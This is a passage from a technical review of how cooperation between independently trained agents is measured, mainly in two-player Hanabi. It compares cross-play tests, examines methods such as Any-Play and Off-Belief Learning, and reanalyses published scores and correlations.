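Reported errors do not always reflect the differences between training runs. Lucas and Allen give a standard error of 0.01 for SAD's cross-play score and attribute its small size to the large number of games. Playing 2,500 games per pair shows very precisely how the 25 agents they tested play together, but the standard error does not measure how much the score would change if someone trained 25 new ones.

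Treating each pair as a separate observation is better but still misleading, because pairs that share a run are not independent, which makes the standard error wrong. Forkel and colleagues show that the average over all pairs is still unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the experiment.

Suppose each run has its own level of compatibility, and a pair's score is the sum of its two runs' levels. With twelve runs, the average score depends on twelve independent numbers, but the usual formula treats the 66 pairs as 66 independent results and gives a standard error about 3.6 times too small.

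Forkel and colleagues' remedy, using each run only once, works for any number of players. For a game with n players, the tester trains m separate groups of n runs and calculates one cross-play score X for each group. The estimates are:

Mean = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₘ) / m

Standard error = s / √m, where s is the standard deviation of the m scores

To get a valid standard error, the tester has to ignore most of the available pairings. In the simple case above this loses no information, since six separate pairs already contain all twelve levels. It loses much more when scores depend on whether two particular runs match, because the discarded pairs then contain new information.

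Testing only a few runs can also miss incompatible conventions. Wolski and colleagues observe that cross-play scores tend to be multimodal, meaning they cluster around several separate values. If an algorithm's runs are equally likely to settle on either of two incompatible conventions, there is a 1 in 8 chance that four runs will all settle on the same one. The tester would then see perfect cross-play and no sign of the other convention. With eight runs, the chance falls to 1 in 128. The standard error would not reveal the problem, because it is close to zero when all the observed scores are alike.

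### Different implementations of one algorithm

As a substitute for independent implementations, Wolski and colleagues use cross-implementation cross-play, which pairs agents trained with the same algorithm but different versions of its code. They compare the average for pairs from the same implementation with different seeds to the average for pairs from different implementations. If the second average were clearly lower, ordinary tests that vary only the seed would overstate how well independently built agents cooperate.

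Their experiment used Other-Play in Yokai, with independent PPO as the underlying learning algorithm. After a first round with three types of network and two entropy coefficients, they produced further versions by changing details that earlier research had found to affect PPO:

- λ, and the discount factor, which sets how much later points count;
- whether the learning rate falls during training or stays constant;
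- limits on the size of each update to the network and to the critic's predictions;
- the method for drawing the starting weights;
- the number of hidden layers, and the number of batches into which training divides its data.

This produced 22 implementations. Wolski and colleagues trained each with eight seeds, giving 176 policies. They then discarded the 11 implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play, since weak players would score badly with anyone. The remaining 11 all used networks with memory.

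| Pairs | Mean cross-play | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within one implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Across implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference of 0.04 points is no evidence that changing the implementation made cooperation harder. The intervals are wide enough to allow a true gap of roughly 0.3 points, or about 6% of the score, but a loss as large as those in Hanabi would have been obvious.

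This is consistent with Forkel and colleagues' finding that λ and entropy matter a great deal, because a setting can lower cross-play within an implementation and across implementations by the same amount, leaving no gap between the two averages. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, for the versions tested, pairing agents from different code lowers scores no more than pairing agents from different seeds of the same code.

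Weak runs can also affect an average. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably poorer policies than the rest. Wolski and colleagues argue that these three would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings if every seed played every other, where 18 of the 28 pairs would include at least one of them. But the expected share of affected pairs is the same, about 64%, if the tester instead divides the seeds at random into four separate pairs. Using each seed once gives a valid standard error but doesn't reduce the influence of weak seeds on the average. More runs are needed to tell whether three weak seeds in eight is typical of the implementation.

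The result covers one game, one learning algorithm and one method for coordinating with strangers. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether it holds for Off-Belief Learning, for Q-learning or in other games. They also made all the variants themselves, changing details of PPO rather than of Other-Play. Separate teams might interpret Other-Play differently, for instance by including different symmetries of the game, and the experiment did not test this. Removing the weak implementations is reasonable, since a competent team would probably notice a low self-play score and fix its code, but it restricts the finding to versions that already work. Broader tests would need a lot of computing, since each run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor and this experiment alone may have needed close to 1,600 hours.

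### Runs of a language model

Agents built on large language models need a different definition of a run, because they can play a new game from a written description without further training. Hayler and colleagues treat each generated answer as equivalent to a training run. In part of their study, a model reads a game's description and writes a program that plays every seat. They generate two programs independently from the same model and let each take one seat, as a tester would pair agents from two seeds. Averaged over five models, the programs scored clearly lower with each other than with themselves, so even one model given identical instructions can produce incompatible strategies.

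Developers can also describe the same game in different words. Hayler and colleagues tested this with agents that choose each move directly instead of writing a program, changing the description of the cat-or-dog game but not its rewards. One version used a red and a blue light as signals instead of a light that is on or off, and another was written entirely in German. With the coloured lights, OpenAI's GPT models paid to show Bob the pet more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did so less often. A test in which every agent reads the same text would not detect this source of disagreement, just as a test that varies only the seed does not detect differences in code.

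## What cross-play between algorithms measures

Agents can differ in seed, network and code and still share a training algorithm. Inter-algorithm cross-play removes this common ground. Lucas and Allen define its score for a set of algorithms, C. If Π(α) is the distribution of policies that algorithm α produces, the score of α is:

Inter-algorithm cross-play score = E[J(π, π′)], where π is a draw from Π(α) and π′ is a draw from Π(β), for an algorithm β in C other than α

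In the intra-algorithm formula, both draws come from Π(α). The intra-algorithm and inter-algorithm scores therefore average over entirely different pairs, and their definitions allow them to differ widely.

The new formula also needs a probability for each partner algorithm, which Lucas and Allen don't specify. Suppose an algorithm averages 20 points with 10 agents from one partner algorithm and 5 points with 30 agents from another. Its score is 12.5 if the two partner algorithms count equally, but 8.75 if every agent counts equally.

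Unlike intra-algorithm cross-play, inter-algorithm cross-play can also score a single agent. The tester keeps the agent's policy π fixed and averages its score over the partners, so one training run of the agent's algorithm is enough.

### Why there is a one-sided version

C could in principle contain every possible algorithm, but in practice it is a panel chosen by the tester. Lucas and Allen conclude that scores from different panels are not comparable and that the choice of panel can favour a particular kind of algorithm. If most of the partners come from Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and Any-Play, other algorithms designed to play with strangers may have an unfair advantage.

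One-sided cross-play is their attempt to reduce this advantage without giving up modern learned agents as partners. They put the algorithms not designed for cooperation with strangers in a set B, which in their experiment contains IQL, VDN and SAD. The formula becomes:

One-sided cross-play score = E[J(π, π′)], where π is a draw from Π(α), π′ is a draw from Π(β), α is in C but not in B, and β is in B

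The test is one-sided because only the agent being tested may come from an algorithm designed to cooperate with unfamiliar agents. The partners come from IQL, VDN and SAD, which receive no one-sided scores themselves. Without those scores as a baseline, readers cannot tell whether the specialised methods cooperate with these partners any better than an ordinary algorithm would.

### Partners out of the blue

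Inter-algorithm cross-play suits a developer whose agent will meet partners built by people the developer has no agreement with. In an article by his employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Allen describes the question as how well an agent can collaborate "if you just drop in a partner out of the blue". Wolski and colleagues instead assume the parties have agreed on an algorithm.

The two situations call for different tests, but researchers sometimes treat these tests as stricter and looser versions of the same one. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that intra-algorithm cross-play is not rigorous on its own, because agents with the same architecture may have implicit knowledge of one another. That objection is serious if the partners will be arbitrary strangers, but much weaker if the designers have agreed to use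 the same method.

The problem of cooperating with arbitrary unfamiliar agents is older than either test. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that can work with previously unknown teammates on tasks to which they can all contribute. In two of their examples, the developer controls only one member of the team. One is a rescue robot working at an earthquake site with robots from other parts of the world, and the other is a new program that has to work with old software nobody can change any longer.

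They propose the following procedure for comparing two candidates:

1. Choose a range of tasks and a pool of potential teammates.
2. Draw a task at random, then draw a team from the pool that can perform it to a minimum standard.
3. Remove a random member of the team.
4. Put each candidate in the vacant place in turn and record the team's score.
5. Repeat the process and add up the scores. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and those tasks.

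In two-player Hanabi, cross-play typically means replacing one player in a pair that trained together. The remaining player is known to be able to play well, since it was half of a successful team.

Ad hoc teamwork therefore involves some assumptions about the partners. The partners need not share an algorithm with the candidate or even know they are in a team, but each must be competent in some combination with others from the pool. Stone and colleagues also assume that the candidates know the pool, though not which of its members they will meet. The pool can be infinite, and the candidates may then know only a limit on their teammates' abilities, such as a top speed of two metres per second.

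### The Hanabi competition

*The 2018 Hanabi competition*, by Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, describes a competition with both familiar and unfamiliar partners, held four years before Lucas and Allen published their formulas. Each entry played with copies of itself in the mirror track, and in the mixed track with seven agents whose identities the organisers had kept secret. The entries played games with two to five players, 1,000 in the mirror track and 7,000 in the mixed track, and had 40 milliseconds for each move.

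| Entry | Mirror track | Mixed track |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search (winner) | 20.57 | 13.24 |
| Evolved rules (runner-up) | 17.52 | 12.85 |
| Random moves | 1.27 | 5.12 |

James Goodman won both tracks with two variants of a program that searches through possible continuations of the game. For the mixed track, he added a model that guesses which of several published strategies the partner is using. This gave his entry some information about the likely pool of partners, which Stone and colleagues allow. Bard and colleagues note that it also relied on a human convention that a card is playable when a partner hints at it.

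The winner lost more than seven points between the tracks, but unfamiliar conventions may not explain the whole drop. It averaged between 13.10 and 18.71 with five of its seven partners, but only 4.61 and 3.48 with the other two. One of these was a hand-written agent that scored very badly even with copies of itself, and the other was a deliberately flawed player that took reckless risks. Without these two partners, the winner's mixed score would have been about 16.9, so they account for roughly half of the difference between the tracks.

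Weak partners also narrowed the gap between the entries. The winner led by about three points in the mirror track and by 0.39 in the mixed track. Walton-Rivers and colleagues say that modelling the partner doesn't seem to have helped much, perhaps because of the choice of partners. For the 2019 competition they planned a wider range of partners and a new track in which agents could play several games with the same partners and learn about them.

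Lucas and Allen cite the winning scores from 2018, rounded to 20.6 and 13.2, as a historical example of the difference between the two settings. These scores are not directly comparable with later two-player results, because they are averages over games with two to five players and count the cards played before a team lost its last life.

### Nine algorithms and 128 agents

Lucas and Allen assembled 128 agents for two-player Hanabi. They obtained 104 from three earlier papers and trained the other 24 with Any-Play. They then paired every agent with every agent, including itself, in both seats. Each of the 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairings played 2,500 games, for a total of almost 41 million.

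| Algorithm | Agents | Self-play | Intra-algorithm | Inter-algorithm | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 12 | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| VDN | 13 | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 25 | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD+AUX | 25 | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD+OP | 12 | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD+AUX+OP | 12 | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| OBL | 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD+AP | 12 | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
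| SAD+AUX+AP | 12 | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

The published standard errors, which reflect the number of games rather than of training runs, are all 0.02 or less.

Off-Belief Learning has the highest intra-algorithm score and the lowest inter-algorithm score. Its agents lose no points when they play with agents from other runs of the same algorithm, but they average only 5.2 out of 25 with agents from the other eight algorithms, and only 1 with IQL, VDN and SAD agents. Lucas and Allen attribute this to separate runs converging on one way of playing that agents from other algorithms don't share.

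The best inter-algorithm score is 14.2, almost ten points below what most of these agents achieve with their training partners. The one-sided scores are lower, and none exceeds 7.4.

### Any-Play

The agents with the best scores on both inter-algorithm tests came from Any-Play, which prepares an agent for many kinds of partner while training it with only one. Lucas and Allen train two players together, a "specializer" and an "accommodator". At the start of each game, the program draws a random number z and shows it only to the specializer. The accommodator must play Hanabi while working out z from its partner's behaviour. The team's reward is the usual game reward plus λ log q(z), where q(z) is the probability that the accommodator assigns to the correct number and λ sets the weight of this term. The term is zero when q(z) is 1 and becomes more negative as q(z) falls. The specializer therefore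 learns a recognisably different style for each number, though every style must still score points. The accommodator learns to recognise and respond to these styles.

The number of styles can matter a great deal. Lucas and Allen also tried Any-Play on the cat-or-dog game, with ten runs for each number of styles from one to six. With four styles, agents from all ten runs were compatible and matched the best result of Off-Belief Learning. With any other number, some pairs still failed. Alice has four possible moves, and the training prioritized identifying the style, so with four styles she used her single move to reveal it. The lamp then carried no information about the pet, and Bob learned to guess only when he could see the pet. In Hanabi, the method was less sensitive to the number of styles. Lucas and Allen used 16 or 64, depending on the network, and report that several other numbers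 also did well.

Any-Play's success calls for some caution because its designers also defined the tests on which it did best. They chose its number of styles through a parameter search but took the agents they compared it with ready-made from earlier work. But the same agents served as partners, and since other researchers had trained them for other purposes, they were not made to suit Any-Play.

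The table also shows how much Any-Play itself contributes. Adding it to plain SAD raises the inter-algorithm score from 7.3 to 10.3, which is still below the 11.1 of IQL, the simplest algorithm in the panel. Other-Play raises SAD's score to 12.2, and the auxiliary task raises it to 13.1. Any-Play adds another 1.1 points to SAD+AUX, whereas Other-Play adds nothing. It also has the advantage of needing no Hanabi-specific knowledge, unlike Other-Play and the auxiliary task. Any-Play's lead is clearer in one-sided cross-play, where both Any-Play algorithms score higher than all the others.

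The Any-Play agents' low self-play scores, 21.6 and 22.5, measure something different from the other scores in that column. The accommodator trains with the specializer, but the evaluation pairs it with a copy of itself, so even its self-play scores come from a pairing that never occurred in training.

### A puzzle in the one-sided scores

The one-sided column is hard to reconcile with the inter-algorithm column. In the inter-algorithm column, the 50 IQL, VDN and SAD agents average about 8.8 points with partners from other algorithms. In the one-sided column, they average only about 5.8 with the 78 agents from the other six algorithms. Both can be true only if IQL, VDN and SAD agents average about 16 points when paired with agents from another of those three algorithms, or about 21 if each algorithm counts equally rather than each agent.

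That would be remarkable, since agents from these algorithms average between 4.5 and 11.9 with partners from the same algorithm. It would also mean that ordinary algorithms cooperate with one another far better than any of the specialised methods cooperates with them. More likely, the two columns were calculated differently, for example with different rules for games in which the team loses all its lives. One-sided scores for IQL, VDN and SAD would show whether this is the case. Until those scores are available, comparisons within the one-sided column are safer than comparisons between it and the other columns.

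### How closely the tests agree

Lucas and Allen measure agreement between the tests with the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. They report a coefficient of 0.24 between intra- and inter-algorithm scores, which they call a modest positive correlation. On its own, this figure suggests that a method's score on one test predicts very little of its score on the other.

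That impression depends almost entirely on Off-Belief Learning. Without it, the correlation across the other eight algorithms is about 0.95. The last two columns below are calculated from the rounded scores in the main table. Any row with one-sided scores covers only six algorithms, or five without Off-Belief Learning.

| Scores compared | Published | Recomputed | Without Off-Belief Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
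| Intra-algorithm and inter-algorithm | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Intra-algorithm and one-sided | −0.08 | −0.59 | 0.07 |
| Inter-algorithm and one-sided | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Self-play and inter-algorithm | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.05 |

Among the eight algorithms other than Off-Belief Learning, each extra point in intra-algorithm cross-play goes with about 0.37 extra points in inter-algorithm cross-play, and the two tests give much the same ranking. If Off-Belief Learning followed this pattern, it would score about 15 with other algorithms' agents, but it scores 5.2. The experiment doesn't support the claim that the two tests are nearly unrelated, because only one of the nine algorithms departs sharply from the pattern.

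The correlation of 0.95 does not establish a general rule either. The eight algorithms are closely related. Six are built on SAD, and the three with the highest inter-algorithm scores all include the auxiliary task. One useful ingredient could raise both intra-algorithm and inter-algorithm scores and produce most of the correlation. Even the original 0.24 is very uncertain, because a standard 95% confidence interval for nine independent algorithms would run from about −0.5 to 0.8.

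The exception also matters more than its share of the data suggests, because it shows that intra-algorithm cross-play can distinguish poor methods from decent ones and still be unreliable for choosing the best. Someone who used it to choose a method would have picked Off-Belief Learning, which has the top score. But the order of the top three methods reverses completely in inter-algorithm cross-play. Off-Belief Learning drops from 24.2 to 5.2, SAD+AUX+OP from 22.1 to 13.1, and SAD+AUX+AP from 20.4 to 14.2.

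Without Off-Belief Learning, by contrast, one-sided cross-play scores have almost no correlation with intra-algorithm scores. SAD+OP, SAD+AUX and SAD+AUX+OP have intra-algorithm scores ranging from 15.3 to 22.1, but their one-sided scores are almost identical. The strong published correlation between the two kinds of inter-algorithm score also depends on including Off-Belief Learning, which scores poorly on both. The one-sided results warrant caution because these comparisons include very few algorithms and the published correlation of −0.08 with intra-algorithm scores doesn't match the scores in the main table.

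### Better with strangers of another kind

In two of the nine algorithms, agents score higher with partners from other algorithms than with partners from their own. SAD agents average 4.5 points with one another and 7.3 with agents from other algorithms. VDN agents average 8.1 with one another and 9.2 with agents from other algorithms. Off-Belief Learning agents score much higher with one another, so neither score sets an upper or lower limit on the other.

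The swerving robots show how this can happen. Robots from separate self-play runs crash half the time when they meet, but another algorithm might produce a robot that watches which way its partner moves and reacts in time. The first robots would never crash into that one, even though they don't adapt to their partners. Similarly, the Hanabi competition entry that moved at random did better in the mixed track because its partners were more competent, especially in five-player games, where it had four of them.

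This weakens the case for using intra-algorithm cross-play as a quick first check, which assumes that partners from the same algorithm are among the easiest unfamiliar partners to cooperate with. For SAD they were harder than average, so a tester who rejected every method with a low intra-algorithm score could discard an agent that does better with other partners. Rejecting SAD would have mattered little in this panel, since its inter-algorithm score was also poor.

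A high inter-algorithm score is similarly ambiguous, because it may reflect the partners' flexibility rather than the tested agent's. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, tried to separate the two. They built an agent called R3D2, which reads the state of a Hanabi game as text and learns through ordinary self-play. They paired it with IQL, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning agents, using three seeds per method and 1,000 games for each pair.

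R3D2 agents did about as well with R3D2 agents from other training runs as in self-play, and they cooperated with Off-Belief Learning agents better than IQL and Other-Play agents did. To find out whether R3D2 or Off-Belief Learning was adapting, Sudhakar and colleagues paired each with IQL, which they considered the least flexible partner. R3D2 scored higher than Off-Belief Learning with both IQL and Other-Play agents, so they concluded that it was more flexible. Similarity could explain part of this result. R3D2 learns through self-play in much the same way as IQL, and the researchers suspect that some of their Other-Play runs failed to exploit the game's symmetries and produced agents similar to IQL's.

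## Why an algorithm can excel on one test and fail the other

Among the nine algorithms that Lucas and Allen compared, Off-Belief Learning scored best when its agents from separate training runs played together and worst when they played with agents from other algorithms. Its training method helps explain both results, because it removes the arbitrary choices that make separate runs diverge but does not prepare an agent for partners that have made such choices.

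### How Off-Belief Learning reads a partner's moves

A Hanabi player has to work out their own cards partly from what their partner does, which requires assuming how the partner chooses moves. In self-play this assumption is circular, because the meaning of a blue hint depends on when the partner gives blue hints, which depends on how the partner expects the player to respond.

Hu and colleagues break the circle by fixing the assumption in advance. They start from a policy π₀, usually one that moves at random, and train a new policy π₁ that chooses each move as follows:

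1. Estimate how likely each possible hand is, assuming that π₀ made every past move.
2. For each available action, estimate the team's future score if the agent takes that action now and all players follow π₁ afterwards.
3. Give actions with higher estimates a higher probability.

If h is the agent's history and Q(a | h) is the estimate for action a, the rule is:

π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(a | h) / T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | h) / T), summing over all available actions a′

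The temperature T controls how strongly the agent favours the best action. When T is close to zero, it almost always takes that action.

A random player's choice of hint doesn't depend on a plan, so the hint conveys only its literal content. The agent still gives hints that its partner can use, because it expects sensible play from now on. When T is close to zero, Hu and colleagues call the result an optimal grounded policy, meaning the best policy that draws no conclusions from a partner's choices.

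Suppose Bob sees a lit lamp in the cat-or-dog game and assumes that Alice acts at random. She would then light it equally often for a cat and a dog, so he still considers both equally likely. Guessing would earn ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 points on average, so he leaves for 0.5 points. If Alice removes the barrier, he sees the pet and earns 10. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 points from signalling, 1 from leaving and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it.

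### Why separate runs agree

Hu and colleagues prove that each starting policy leads to exactly one π₁ for any fixed temperature above zero. They work backwards from the last move, where the player's beliefs depend only on the rules and π₀, so the value of every action is fixed. The formula converts these values into probabilities and gives equally valuable actions the same probability, so there are no ties to break arbitrarily. This fixes the values at the move before it, and so on back to the start of the game.

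Designers who independently compute π₁ from the same π₀ therefore score as well together as if one of them had computed the whole team's policy. Their agreement doesn't ensure a high score, and it is guaranteed only when players move in turn. Designers can convert a simultaneous-move game by putting the moves in order and hiding the earlier ones, but the order they choose may change the policy.

The lever game, converted in this way, shows how limited the guarantee is. The second player assumes that the first chose at random among all ten levers, so each of the nine better levers has an expected reward of 0.1 and the tenth has 0.09. With a temperature close to zero, the second player picks at random among the nine, and the first player can do no better than the same. Every run would learn this policy, so self-play and cross-play scores would match, but both would be only about 0.11, compared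 with 0.9 for Other-Play.

In Hanabi, grounded play already works well. The first level of Off-Belief Learning averages 20.92 points in self-play without relying on conventions, and the player knows the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays for certain. To improve on this, Hu and colleagues repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀ to produce a second level, and continue up to a fourth.

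A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. Level-1 agents tend to give helpful hints about useful cards, so a level-2 agent takes a hint as a sign that the card matters. If a partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner has seen a reason against it. Conventions return at these higher levels, but they are derived from play at the level below instead of arising by chance.

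The guarantee is weaker in practice because neural networks only approximate the calculation. In the cat-or-dog game, Hu and colleagues' higher-level runs began to diverge because some situations rarely occurred in training and each new level amplified the errors.

### Agreement on a convention that others lack

The proof covers only agents that start from the same π₀ and apply the same rule, not partners trained in other ways. Suppose Bob was trained with Off-Belief Learning, and Alice learned through self-play to light the lamp to signal a dog. Bob ignores her signal and leaves, so the team scores half a point. Alice and her own training partner would have scored 10.

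A self-play partner can also misread the Off-Belief Learning agent's hints. A level-1 agent that hints blue is only pointing out which cards are blue. A partner that learned in self-play to read "blue" as "play your leftmost card" may play a card that doesn't fit. The Off-Belief Learning agent doesn't expect this because it assumes that its partner will respond as π₁ would.

Moving to a higher level changes which partners an agent plays well with. Hu and colleagues tested their agents with two partners that use different kinds of hint. Rank Bot, trained with Other-Play, signals a playable card by hinting its rank. Color Bot received extra reward for colour hints early in training and mostly hints colours. The first row of the table shows Other-Play agents for comparison.

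| Agent | With its own kind, other runs | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Level 2 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level 3 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Between levels 2 and 4, Off-Belief Learning gains half a point with its own runs and three points with Color Bot, but loses a point and a half with Rank Bot. The loss is about 2.3 times its combined standard error and is based on five runs, so chance may account for part of it. Still, one would expect this pattern if the higher levels develop conventions closer to Color Bot's.

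Other-Play has the same problem in a more extreme form. Its runs in this experiment consistently settled on rank hints, so they cooperate well with one another and with Rank Bot, which was one of those runs. They average about 4 points with Color Bot. An algorithm can therefore get a high intra-algorithm score by reaching the same convention every time, even if agents with another convention can't interpret it.

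### Measuring similarity between partners

These comparisons suggest that an agent does well with strangers that behave like its training partner. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* tests this idea with a measure called conditional policy similarity. The agent plays a number of games with a test partner. For each of the test partner's decisions, the tester checks what the training partner would have done with the same history. If π is the agent's policy, πₒ the test partner's and πₚ the training partner's, the measure is:

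Similarity = the probability that πₒ(τ) = πₚ(τ), for histories τ from games between π and πₒ

If the two partners would choose the same action in 700 of 1,000 decisions, the similarity is 0.7. It is called "conditional" because it depends on the agent π. Different agents lead their partners into different situations, so two policies may agree almost completely in games with one agent and much less with another.

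The experiment used ten seeds each of IQL, VDN and SAD, and every agent had trained with copies of itself. The 30 models formed 900 ordered pairs, including each model with itself, and each pair played 10,000 games of Hanabi. For each algorithm, the study calculated the correlation between similarity and score across its agents' games with all 30 models. The correlations ranged from 0.874 for IQL to 0.905 for SAD, so a straight line accounts for roughly 76% to 82% of the variation in scores.

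If the same relationship holds more widely, it would explain why the two tests can disagree. Intra-algorithm cross-play depends on how similar an algorithm's runs are to one another, while inter-algorithm cross-play depends on how similar they are to agents from other algorithms. Off-Belief Learning produces nearly identical policies across runs, but these may be unlike those of other algorithms. An algorithm's runs can also differ so much that agents from other algorithms are no harder to play with than agents from its own other runs, as happened with VDN.

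This explanation of Off-Belief Learning's scores is an inference, because the study didn't include that algorithm. All 30 of the study's models were trained by ordinary self-play, with nothing added to help them deal with unfamiliar partners. An agent that could recognise and adapt to several conventions might do well with partners very unlike the one it trained with, which would weaken the correlation.

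The correlation also doesn't show that similarity causes good scores. The measure uses histories from the test games, so poor cooperation could lower the measured similarity by leading players into unusual positions where even fairly similar policies choose different moves. Similarity and scores could also both depend on a third factor, such as how well each agent has learned the basics of the game.

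Some of the data points also make the relationship look more certain than it is. In 30 of the 900 pairings, a model plays with itself. Similarity is then 1 by definition, and the score is usually high. Although few, these pairings lie at one end of the line and can strengthen the correlation. The other 870 pairings are not independent, since they reuse the same 30 models.

Similarity also weights every decision equally, although some matter far more than others. Two partners may differ in dozens of harmless discards, or only in one move that loses the team its last life. An average over all decisions doesn't show which kind of difference occurred.

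### Training with an unreliable partner

The policy-similarity paper then tries to raise scores without making partners more alike, since a designer can't control who the agent will meet. Its method, Similarity-Based Robust Training, starts with 400 epochs of ordinary self-play. For the next 100 epochs, the program replaces 20% of the partner's moves with random legal alternatives. In the study's tests, random replacements worked better than using the best or the worst alternative.

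| Algorithm | Intra-algorithm, before | Intra-algorithm, after | Inter-algorithm, before | Inter-algorithm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 13.55 | 15.72 | 12.39 | 13.25 |
| VDN | 7.70 | 11.38 | 9.97 | 12.14 |
| SAD | 14.12 | 14.70 | 11.32 | 13.19 |

Both scores rose for all three algorithms, though SAD's intra-algorithm gain is only about half its combined standard error. The inter-algorithm partners were ordinary agents from the other two algorithms, so the inter-algorithm gains don't depend on both sides having the new training. A designer therefore doesn't always have to sacrifice one score for the other.

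The random moves may help because they make the partner's signals less reliable, which discourages the agent from depending on elaborate conventions. They also lead the agent into positions that its usual partner would never create.

### Situations the agent never met in training

A neural network can choose poorly in positions that its training games seldom reached. A new partner hints, discards and plays differently, so the game can reach such positions even when neither player has misread a signal. Researchers call this change in the inputs between training and use covariate shift. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui and colleagues study it both within Off-Belief Learning's training and in games with new partners.

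During training, the problem affects the belief model, a network that estimates which cards a player holds. At the first level, it learns from games between random players, who score close to zero. It then guesses hands for a policy that reaches about 20 points in much longer games. Cui and colleagues widened this gap by allowing two lives instead of three and by letting impossible guesses corrupt the training data. The ordinary belief model then produced a possible hand at only 83% of time steps.

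Off-team belief learning addresses this problem by training the belief model partly on positions from the stronger policy's games, while still interpreting the moves as if the weaker policy had made them. This raised the share of time steps with a possible hand to over 99.5% and the first-level cross-play score from 16.71 to 21.15. Unfamiliar situations can therefore lower a method's intra-algorithm score even when the method has only one correct solution in theory.

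To prepare an agent for new partners, Cui and colleagues applied the same idea to the policy itself. They collected 3,200 games from a target partner, such as Rank Bot, and used them for half of the agent's training. The agent still interpreted past moves as Off-Belief Learning normally does, and training still assumed that its partner would respond as an Off-Belief Learning agent. The agent could therefore become familiar with the positions Rank Bot creates without learning what Rank Bot's hints mean.

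The average score with Rank Bot rose from 14.47 to 15.66. This gain is about 1.4 times its combined standard error, so it could be due to chance, and it closes only a small part of the nine-point gap between the agents' scores with Rank Bot and their scores with one another. In a similar experiment with an agent trained on human games, the score rose by less than half a point. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some covariate shift remains.

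Before the extra training, the team lost all its lives in 6,891 games with Rank Bot, and Cui and colleagues attribute 1,619 of these losses to the Off-Belief Learning agent. After the training, the team lost 6,048 games this way, and the number attributed to that agent fell by about a quarter, to 1,208. Rank Bot caused more than three-quarters of the losses both before and after. The training did not change Rank Bot's policy, so Rank Bot could still misread hints or face positions that were new to it.

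Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, where they trained k-level agents one level after another. A fifth-level agent averaged 22.77 points with the fourth-level agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with fourth-level agents from other runs. The share of games in which the team lost all its lives rose from 0.4% to 19.8%.

In more than 90% of the lost games, the agent predicted a positive value for the fatal card play and negative values for the safe alternatives, hinting and discarding. A misread hint could explain why the agent expected the card to fit, but it less easily explains why the agent rated harmless moves as bad. Those ratings suggest that the network was in a position it had not learned to evaluate.

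When Cui and colleagues trained all the levels together, each agent had to cope with a partner that kept changing. The loss rate with fourth-level agents from other runs was then only 0.6%, and the average score was 23.16. The earlier 19.8% had a standard error of 18 percentage points, though, so those failures probably came mostly from a few runs. Training the levels together also made the agents rely less on private conventions, so the improvement doesn't come from familiarity alone.

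### How long adaptation takes

If an agent fails because its partner uses an unfamiliar convention, it might learn that convention by playing more games with the same partner. *Towards Few-Shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measured how long this takes in Hanabi. The study continued to train agents from five methods (IQL, VDN, versions of both with Other-Play, and Off-Belief Learning) with partners whose policies stayed fixed. Agents needed millions of games to adapt to a partner from a different algorithm or with a different network design.

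They summarise the speed of learning with a measure called adaptation regret. It adds up the points an agent misses over T games:

Regret = 25T − the sum of the scores in the T games

An agent that scores 5, 10 and 15 in its first three games has a regret of 75 − 30 = 45. A poor start and slow improvement both increase regret. This makes it hard to interpret on its own, so Nekoei and colleagues also report the scores at different stages.

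Off-Belief Learning had no clear advantage in speed. With the most diverse set of partners, it started from about the same score as IQL, the simplest algorithm in the study. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, and Off-Belief Learning overtook it only after about 200,000. With the two less diverse sets, Off-Belief Learning started much lower and was still behind after 20,000 games. Its eventual lead is also less impressive because the partners included another Off-Belief Learning agent.

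The comparison between methods is tentative because Nekoei and colleagues chose one agent at random to represent each method. The results suggest that these agents could learn to work with unfamiliar partners, but far too slowly for a test that begins scoring with the first game. Even with carefully tuned settings, no method adapted well to a group of partners without playing thousands of games. The results don't rule out fast adaptation, since all the agents used the same ordinary learning procedure during adaptation and none had trained to learn quickly.

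### Whether the partners are at fault

Researchers who develop zero-shot coordination methods have a reply to low inter-algorithm scores. In their k-level paper, Cui and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to demand good results with every strong self-play agent, because in Hanabi, policies that score highly in self-play may overlap very little with policies suitable for coordination. They therefore used Rank Bot and Color Bot, rather than self-play agents, as the unfamiliar partners in their own tests.

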